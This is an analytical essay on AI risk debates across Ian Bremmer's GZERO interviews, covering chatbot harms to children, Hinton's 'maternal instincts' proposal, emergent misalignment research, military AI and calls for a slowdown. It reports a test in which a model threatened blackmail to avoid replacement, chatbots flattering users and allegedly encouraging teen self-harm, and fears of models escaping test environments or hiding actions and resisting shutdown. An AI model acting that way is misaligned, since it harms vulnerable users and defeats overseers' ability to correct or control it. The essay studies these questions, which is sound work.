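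He gave better evidence for it later in the interview. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler, which Musk didn't want, and in a test an AI model had threatened to blackmail a company leader to avoid being replaced. Incentives explain why Musk's company released Grok, but not what Grok said. These cases suggest that Bremmer is not entirely right, because owners don't fully control their products and governing the owners would therefore not be enough. They are also slight evidence against Kokotajlo's view, since they show that weaker systems sometimes misbehave openly enough for people to learn from it.

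### Children and liability

Harris was most worried about chatbots that keep people talking. Longer conversations give companies more usage to show investors, so the chatbots flatter users and end their answers by offering to do something else. Many people use ChatGPT for therapy. Harris feared that a child who comes home with exciting or upsetting news will want to tell the AI first.

Harris's organization had advised as experts on three cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged young people to harm themselves. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, had been in a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. Adam Raine, who was 16, began by using ChatGPT for homework, and Harris said that over six months it became a "suicide assistant" and told him not to talk to his parents. Both boys died. The television version left these cases out and kept only general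 references to teenage suicide. Bremmer said the companies don't want such things to happen, and Harris agreed. But Bremmer couldn't understand why a country that tests food and medicines before release requires no similar precaution for products that affect a child's mind.

Harris proposed product liability for AI, limits on AI companions for children and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Under a liability law, a company would be responsible for some of the harm its chatbot causes, which would give it a financial reason to find dangerous behavior before release. Harris thought OpenAI's parental controls had not changed the company's incentives, and said a journalist had got round the controls in under five minutes. Liability suits harms to individual users well, because there is a victim, a product and a company to sue. But it makes companies pay after something has gone wrong, an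 approach Kokotajlo thinks will fail for superintelligence.

### Bremmer on a pause

Near the end, Bremmer said that Harris, like a number of people in the field, seemed to want a pause or at least a slowdown in AI development. Bremmer called this "an utterly impossible position to take". In the podcast transcript, Harris answers only "Yes". On television, he replied that people treat the difficulty of enacting a slowdown as a reason not to try for one. He thought ordinary people would want restraint if someone took them through the evidence.

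Bremmer probably meant that a pause was politically impossible, since he had already asked Harris what was "plausible" given how much of the American economy now depended on AI. Harris took the remark to mean that a pause would be difficult. Bremmer's next words on television were "Let me make it easier for you". He suggested that Harris wanted to restrain only how companies apply AI to society, not to limit racing ahead in industry, and Harris accepted this.

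But the suggestion also reflects Bremmer's preference. He told Harris that he was a big enthusiast for what AI could do for society, and earlier that month he had called for "far better regulations" to protect people's mental and emotional well-being, according to GZERO Media (2025). He seems to have thought a general pause unachievable and undesirable, but wanted strict rules for consumer products. The compromise does not address the danger Kokotajlo described, which arises inside a laboratory when AI automates AI research, before any child has used the product. A slowdown soon became easier to advocate, because leaders of AI companies were calling for one by the fall of 2026.

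### Hinton on jobs and falling leaves

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, appeared on 5 December 2025. In his monologue, Bremmer asked whether AI was destroying jobs. Amazon had cut 14,000 jobs in October, citing efficiency gains from AI, and Target, UPS, Microsoft and IBM had each cut thousands. Yet researchers had mostly found no link between AI and unemployment across the whole labor market. Junior programmers and gig workers were under pressure, but trade wars and inflation had also slowed hiring, and the United States had begun raising interest rates at about the time ChatGPT came out.

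Bremmer also cited a World Bank estimate that 1.2 billion people will enter the global workforce over the next decade, while employers create only 420 million jobs, leaving 780 million people without jobs. This gap comes mainly from population growth in developing countries, and Bremmer didn't say how much AI would add to it. His more relevant point was that many of those countries lack the electricity and broadband to benefit from AI.

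Hinton expected radical disruption in perhaps five years. He said paralegals and new lawyers were already finding it harder to get work, and AI could probably already do a call-center worker's job. He distinguished two kinds of AI bubble. He rejected the first, in which the technology doesn't work, and associated that idea with "old-fashioned symbolic AI people". In the second, which he thought possible, investors lose their money because they expected AI to replace huge numbers of workers and assumed that everything else would go on as normal.

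He also explained why nobody can predict exactly what a language model will answer. Programmers write, and understand, the program that tells a neural network how to adjust the strengths of its connections as it learns. They don't set the strengths themselves, which number about a trillion and depend on the training data. Hinton compared this to a falling leaf. A physicist knows why it sways and how a breeze will move it, but can't say where it will land. For a regulator, reading a company's code is therefore a poor substitute for testing its model.

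### "Maternal instincts"

Hinton said that smarter things generally control less smart ones, and that the only obvious exception he knew was a baby controlling its mother. Evolution has made her unable to bear the sound of crying, and her hormones reward her for looking after the child. He thought that technology leaders imagined superintelligence as a brilliant executive assistant who would carry out their orders, but that such an assistant would soon realize it didn't need the boss. He said people should instead try to build AIs that care more about humans than about themselves.

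A superintelligent AI could presumably rewrite itself, so Hinton needed a reason why the care would last. He imagined asking a mother whether she would like to switch off her maternal instincts and sleep through the baby's crying. Nearly all mothers would refuse, because they know the baby would suffer. An AI that truly cared about people would likewise judge any change to itself by that care, and would reject one that removed it.

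This is a good argument, but it applies equally to bad motives. An AI that wanted something harmful would have the same reason to keep wanting it, so developers would have to get its character right before it became powerful. They would also have trouble checking its character if, as Hinton told Bremmer, AI will be better than people at deception. "Nearly all" is less reassuring than it sounds if a single uncaring superintelligence could do great harm.

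Hinton also expected rival states to share a solution. He argued that no government wants AI to take over, even in a rival country, so if the Chinese discovered how to give AI a lasting maternal instinct, they would tell the Americans at once. Like Bremmer in 2023, he drew a parallel with the Cold War. He is probably right that states would share a finished solution that has no drawbacks. But if it made an AI slower or less useful, each government would have to trust the other to use it.

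Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and longtime friend of Hinton's, called his idea of giving AI maternal instincts "the wrong way to frame it" and argued for "human-centered AI" instead, ABC 17 News reported in August 2025. The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, according to TechCentral.ie. His objection shows that engineers can't copy the human mechanism, though another mechanism might have the same effect. Hinton doesn't seem to have answered either of them directly. He had admitted that the technical details were unclear, according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*, and he was still defending the idea at the end of December in Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025).

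### The chatbot trained to be wrong

Hinton told Bremmer that the main way people can control an AI's character is to show it good behavior in its training data. As evidence that small lessons can spread, he described a "very recent" experiment in which researchers trained a finished chatbot a little more on wrong answers to simple math problems. He said the chatbot hadn't forgotten its math but had learned that giving wrong answers was acceptable, and that it then gave answers it knew to be wrong on other subjects.

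He didn't name the study. The closest match is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025). The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on bad answers, each in one narrow field. CivAI's *Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment of this kind with health, math and law. According to OpenAI, its researchers then asked each copy open-ended questions, and a second model judged what share of the replies was "misaligned". Training on wrong answers in any one of many fields produced misaligned replies in others, while training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

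Hinton's explanation goes further than this, because a misaligned reply isn't necessarily one the model knows to be false. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which came out almost a year after the interview, is closer to what he described. It uses school math problems with tidy worked solutions that end in the wrong number, and concludes that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned.

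The effect is less general than Hinton made it sound. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after a model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping sooner. But larger models were more susceptible, and Hinton's proposal concerns models much larger than these.

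### What the publicity promised

GZERO Media's advertisement for the podcast, *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*, says Hinton is warning that AI will "eventually destroy humanity itself". Hinton told Bremmer that there was "a significant chance" of AI becoming smarter than people and wiping them out. His p(doom), or estimated probability of such a catastrophe, was 10% to 20% that June, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. The advertisement thus presents Hinton as certain of an outcome he thinks is unlikely. It also speaks of programming maternal instincts into AI, although Hinton had corrected Bremmer on this point and said that people don't program AI to do things.

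Other publicity for the Hinton episode was more accurate. GZERO Media (2025) wrote on 8 December that AI "could" wipe out humanity, and quoted Hinton's "significant chance". For the Kokotajlo episode, GZERO Media described only the ending in which AI goes rogue, as Bremmer had in his introduction, so viewers learned of the other ending only from Kokotajlo. GZERO Media (2025) summarized the Harris interview as a call for AI products that maximize "military superiority", but Harris had asked only for parity.

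## The 2026 episodes: biological weapons, the United Nations and the race with China

Harris had wanted the United States to keep military parity with China. In May 2026 Bremmer interviewed Katrina Manson about the Pentagon's use of AI. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program.

GZERO World's *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* (2026), listed for 2 January, repeated a November interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who thought the markets were heading for another 1999 rather than another 1929. That would be a milder version of the investors' bubble Hinton thought possible. GZERO Media (2026) promised a conversation for the summer about AI ethics with Paolo Benanti, a theologian who advises the Vatican, following an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV.

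### Project Maven

When Maven began in 2017, its official purpose was only to find objects in drone video. The Pentagon had so much of it that analysts watched perhaps 4%, and software would search the rest. Manson found that Maven's backers had always wanted to make AI central to how America fights wars, and that they saw the video work as a step towards weapons that act without people. The system now draws on more than 179 streams of data, and Bremmer said that commanders had used it to identify targets from Iran to Venezuela.

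The Marine colonel in charge, Drew Cukor, needed Silicon Valley to build it. He wanted DeepMind, the laboratory Suleyman had co-founded and Google now owned, but had to settle for start-ups and Google's cloud business, which had about four customers at the time. One of the start-ups had been training software to recognize bridal veils and the tiers of wedding cakes. The AI power paradox applied even to the best-funded military in the world, which couldn't build the technology itself and had to persuade companies to help.

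Bremmer thought it "almost inconceivable" that the Pentagon would not use AI when everyone else did, and Manson agreed that the surplus of data was a real problem. He then asked whether AI was increasingly making the decisions. Manson said the military would strongly deny it, because commanders still give the orders. But the 18th Airborne Corps had shown her a decision process that used to involve people at six points. AI had replaced them at three, and at another they only supervised and could step in.

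Where humans still approve strikes, speed can weaken their review. According to GZERO World's *How AI is transforming warfare and the US military with Katrina Manson*, operators click through AI recommendations with little ability to question them. For example, an officer with eight hours to review 240 proposed strikes would have two minutes for each, enough to notice an obvious mistake but not to check the intelligence behind a strike that seems plausible.

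When the United States began using AI to support Ukraine in 2022, the software couldn't recognize tanks in snow because its makers had trained it on desert scenes. Its success rate fell to about 30%. Engineers collected new satellite images, retrained the software overnight and gradually brought the rate back up. Marcus had made the same complaint about driverless cars in unfamiliar scenes, though the quick repair is some evidence against his pessimism. Manson said nobody yet knows whether military AI systems will make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Some advocates of AI warfare who had returned from the front in Ukraine reluctantly told her that "AI atrocities" were now possible.

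Manson's most surprising discovery was Whiplash, a project to build jet skis that carry explosives and find their own targets. The Pentagon has the defense of Taiwan in mind. China could jam the radio link to a remote-controlled boat, but a boat that chooses its own target doesn't need the link. This gives militaries a reason to remove the human operator, and a country that promised to keep one would give up that advantage. GZERO World listed the episode again for 4 September.

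### The dispute over extinction

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. In a post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His warning gained weight when Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), backed him and put his own p(doom) at more than 10% within ten years. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called on his colleagues to meet about the danger.

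Much of the argument that followed was about what such a number means. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) collected p(doom) estimates of 10% to 20% from Hinton, 20% from Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and objected that they confuse risk with uncertainty. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. There is no comparable record of civilizations that built superintelligence, so a p(doom) can only express the strength of someone's belief.

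This makes the difference between 10% and 20% nearly meaningless. The estimates are still useful because they show that several people who know the technology well consider extinction a serious possibility. Gunitsky himself thought the subject deserved attention even if the odds were tiny, given what was at stake.

Other critics thought the danger itself was imaginary. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that larger language models won't be enough, and that the companies get around this by saying their models will work out the rest. He is right that no one has shown a complete path, but METR's estimate that AI was already responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes the companies' answer harder to dismiss.

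Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compared the warnings with a century of failed ones. For example, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards a nuclear war. Mueller's history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster. It is weaker evidence against a 10% chance of disaster, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen, and nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

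Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control of AI. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Hubinger's estimate is compatible with this because it covers the next ten years.

### How Bremmer ranked the risks

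On 16 September, Bremmer (2026) responded to the wave of "doomsday rhetoric" in *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*. The full headline adds that the answer depends on whom you ask and when. This implies, much as Gunitsky did, that p(doom) reveals more about the forecaster than about the world. Bremmer had been harsher in 2023, when he called much of the talk about robots taking over "performative".

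He gave his own ranking two days later, in the GZERO Media monologue *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026). He thinks AI probably won't end the world on its own, and the bigger risk may be that it helps people start a catastrophe they can't control. Franzen ranked the dangers similarly but was thinking more of people who would use AI to oppress others.

Bremmer disagrees with Hubinger less than he seems to, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also thinks AI probably won't end the world. The two differ over how much weight to give a danger of that size compared with likelier ones. Calling human misuse "bigger" could mean that it is more probable or that it would do more harm. In May, Bremmer had been less sure that people were the main problem. He opened the Manson episode with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" and asked what would happen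 if the gun itself walked up to a target and took aim.

Biological weapons were his main example of misuse. GZERO Media's *How AI could make the next global catastrophe easier* (2026) featured the journalist Annie Jacobsen on 20 September. Her book *Biological War: A Scenario* imagines an attack. The episode's argument was that AI makes advanced scientific knowledge easier to obtain, and so may lower the barriers to making such a weapon. Suleyman had given Isaacson the same warning three years earlier. Bremmer and Jacobsen also examined whether safeguards can keep up.

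The germ in Jacobsen's book is a form of plague designed so that the antibiotic that should save the patient kills them instead. She told PBS News' *Annie Jacobsen and Geoff Bennett discuss Biological War on Settle In* that Soviet scientists engineered it during the Cold War, so a state could make such a weapon long before chatbots existed. AI could spread that knowledge to more people, but its part in the danger is limited because they would still need samples, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Governments can also monitor laboratories and equipment sellers.

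The Future of Life Institute's *First 24 Hours of a Bioweapon Attack* explains why she thinks an airborne germ is hard to notice in time. It also covers laboratory oversight, medical stockpiles and public trust. She told PBS that knowledge, rather than panic, is one of the best defenses. Stockpiles and better detection work whether or not AI played a part in the attack, and they don't require Washington and Beijing to trust each other.

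By the end of November Bremmer was asking about less violent effects of AI. In *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, Bremmer (2026) said that governments, companies, schools and families were struggling to keep pace with AI. He wanted people to decide how far to integrate it into themselves once it outperforms them at intellectual work, since it could change their identities and how they think. He also asked what would happen to a society that measures people by money and status if AI freed them from productive work. If people ignore these questions, he warned, "we are in service to the technology." He had insisted to Harris that AI was still a tool, but he now seemed less certain that its users would remain in charge of it. He was worried that people would become dependent on AI, rather than that it would rebel against them.

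### Guterres, Buchanan and the race with China

In GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), a clip dated 27 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity. He warns that an unchecked race between the United States and China will lead to catastrophe for everyone. The conversation focuses on whether the world can agree on regulation before it is too late.

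Bremmer, who had sat on Guterres's advisory body on AI, was a sympathetic interviewer on this subject. At a summit in Abu Dhabi in 2025, he had said that the winners of the AI race would largely determine what society looks like and which ideologies drive it, and concluded that this is "kind of why you need the UN" (GZERO Media, 2025). Microsoft, which is competing in the race, was GZERO's partner for the event.

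But the UN can't make either country slow down, because both hold a veto in the Security Council. The day after the clip, Bremmer (2026) explained in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* why the two countries appeared to be heading for confrontation over AI instead of cooperation.

Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, approached the race from the American side. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* (2026), released on 14 November, began with the question of what winning would mean. The answer determines how much a country would lose by slowing down.

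Harris said the companies believed that winning meant building superintelligence first. If so, a few months' delay might decide the race. Manson had described a different contest, in which she thought the American military considered itself ahead of China in adopting AI, practicing with it and using it in combat. An army can keep that kind of lead with models that are a few months old, so a pause in training the most advanced ones would set it back much less. GZERO Media's *What is the “AI race” anyway?* (2026) traces the race's effects as far as local disputes over where to build data centers.

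Buchanan argued that the United States urgently needs stronger regulation and that competition with China makes it harder to slow down, according to GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026). These positions are compatible, since a rule that makes a company test its models or guard them against theft need not delay it much. Protection against theft would also help the United States stay ahead. Rules that would stop a company from training a model at all are harder to reconcile with that competition.

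GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* (2026) frames the question as whether America can win the race without endangering democracy. The television episode, *The high stakes of the global AI race* (GZERO Media, 2026), was partly about why democracies have particular trouble keeping AI under control. A government that copied China's surveillance methods to stay ahead would lose part of what it was competing to protect. In May, Bremmer had given an example of the danger to democracy, a $30 million contract the Department of Homeland Security had awarded to the defense contractor Palantir for an AI system to find and track people for deportation. He said that the more armies refine such technology in war, the easier it becomes to treat everyone as a potential target.

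### The 2023 plan after three years

Bremmer and Suleyman's plan called for three institutions, of which only the scientific panel clearly exists. The UN advisory body recommended such a panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly created it, with 40 members, in August 2025. It summarizes existing research once a year and doesn't cover military uses, which makes it much like the climate panel Bremmer had in mind. It lacks the inspection powers Suleyman wanted, so it would probably learn of a dangerous flaw only after somebody else had found it. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026, which shows how far the world is from the "impermeable" system the plan required.

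China and the United States began work on arms control and then largely stopped. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful and easy to make, since neither side wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But it came without inspectors and covers only the final decision, and Project Maven shows how much AI can do before that point. A president who makes the decision personally may still rely on software to determine whether missiles are on their way.

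Relations had worsened by September 2026. Gunitsky noted that China's minister of state security had just written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. He added that China's internet regulator had warned about advanced models escaping the closed environments where developers test them, a fear Anthropic's researchers would share. Bremmer had predicted in 2023 that the two governments would cooperate only after AI had caused some crises. The governments now shared some fears, but these had not led to the inspections his plan called for.

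The world needed something like the Geotechnology Stability Board as much as ever. In his September essay, Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards, and their governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He would have had less reason to ask if a board with the powers Bremmer and Suleyman imagined had been operating. But states are unlikely to let an international body take down models while they are racing each other.

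### The companies ask to slow down

Amodei published that essay within days of Hubinger's post. He wrote that developers must slow the pace of AI improvement. Ferguson quotes his call for outside "embedded evaluators" at every leading company in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026). According to Franzen, Amodei also warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

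The heads of four leading AI companies now supported a slowdown. Less than a year earlier, Bremmer had told Harris that wanting a pause or a slowdown was "an utterly impossible position to take". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He still opposed a general pause, but his proposal addresses the danger that Bremmer's compromise with Harris had left out, because it covers what companies do inside their laboratories as well as what they sell to the public.

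Bremmer's claim is easier to defend if he meant that nobody could enact a slowdown. Ferguson, a historian, distrusted the sudden agreement and called the decision "nonrational". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". Critics had raised the same worry about Bremmer and Suleyman's plan, and it is reasonable here too, since a leading company gains from rules that hold back its less advanced competitors. But self-interest doesn't explain Coxon's view, since he had given up his job. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* quotes him telling Fox News that countries had no choice but to cooperate, because an arms race would be disastrous.
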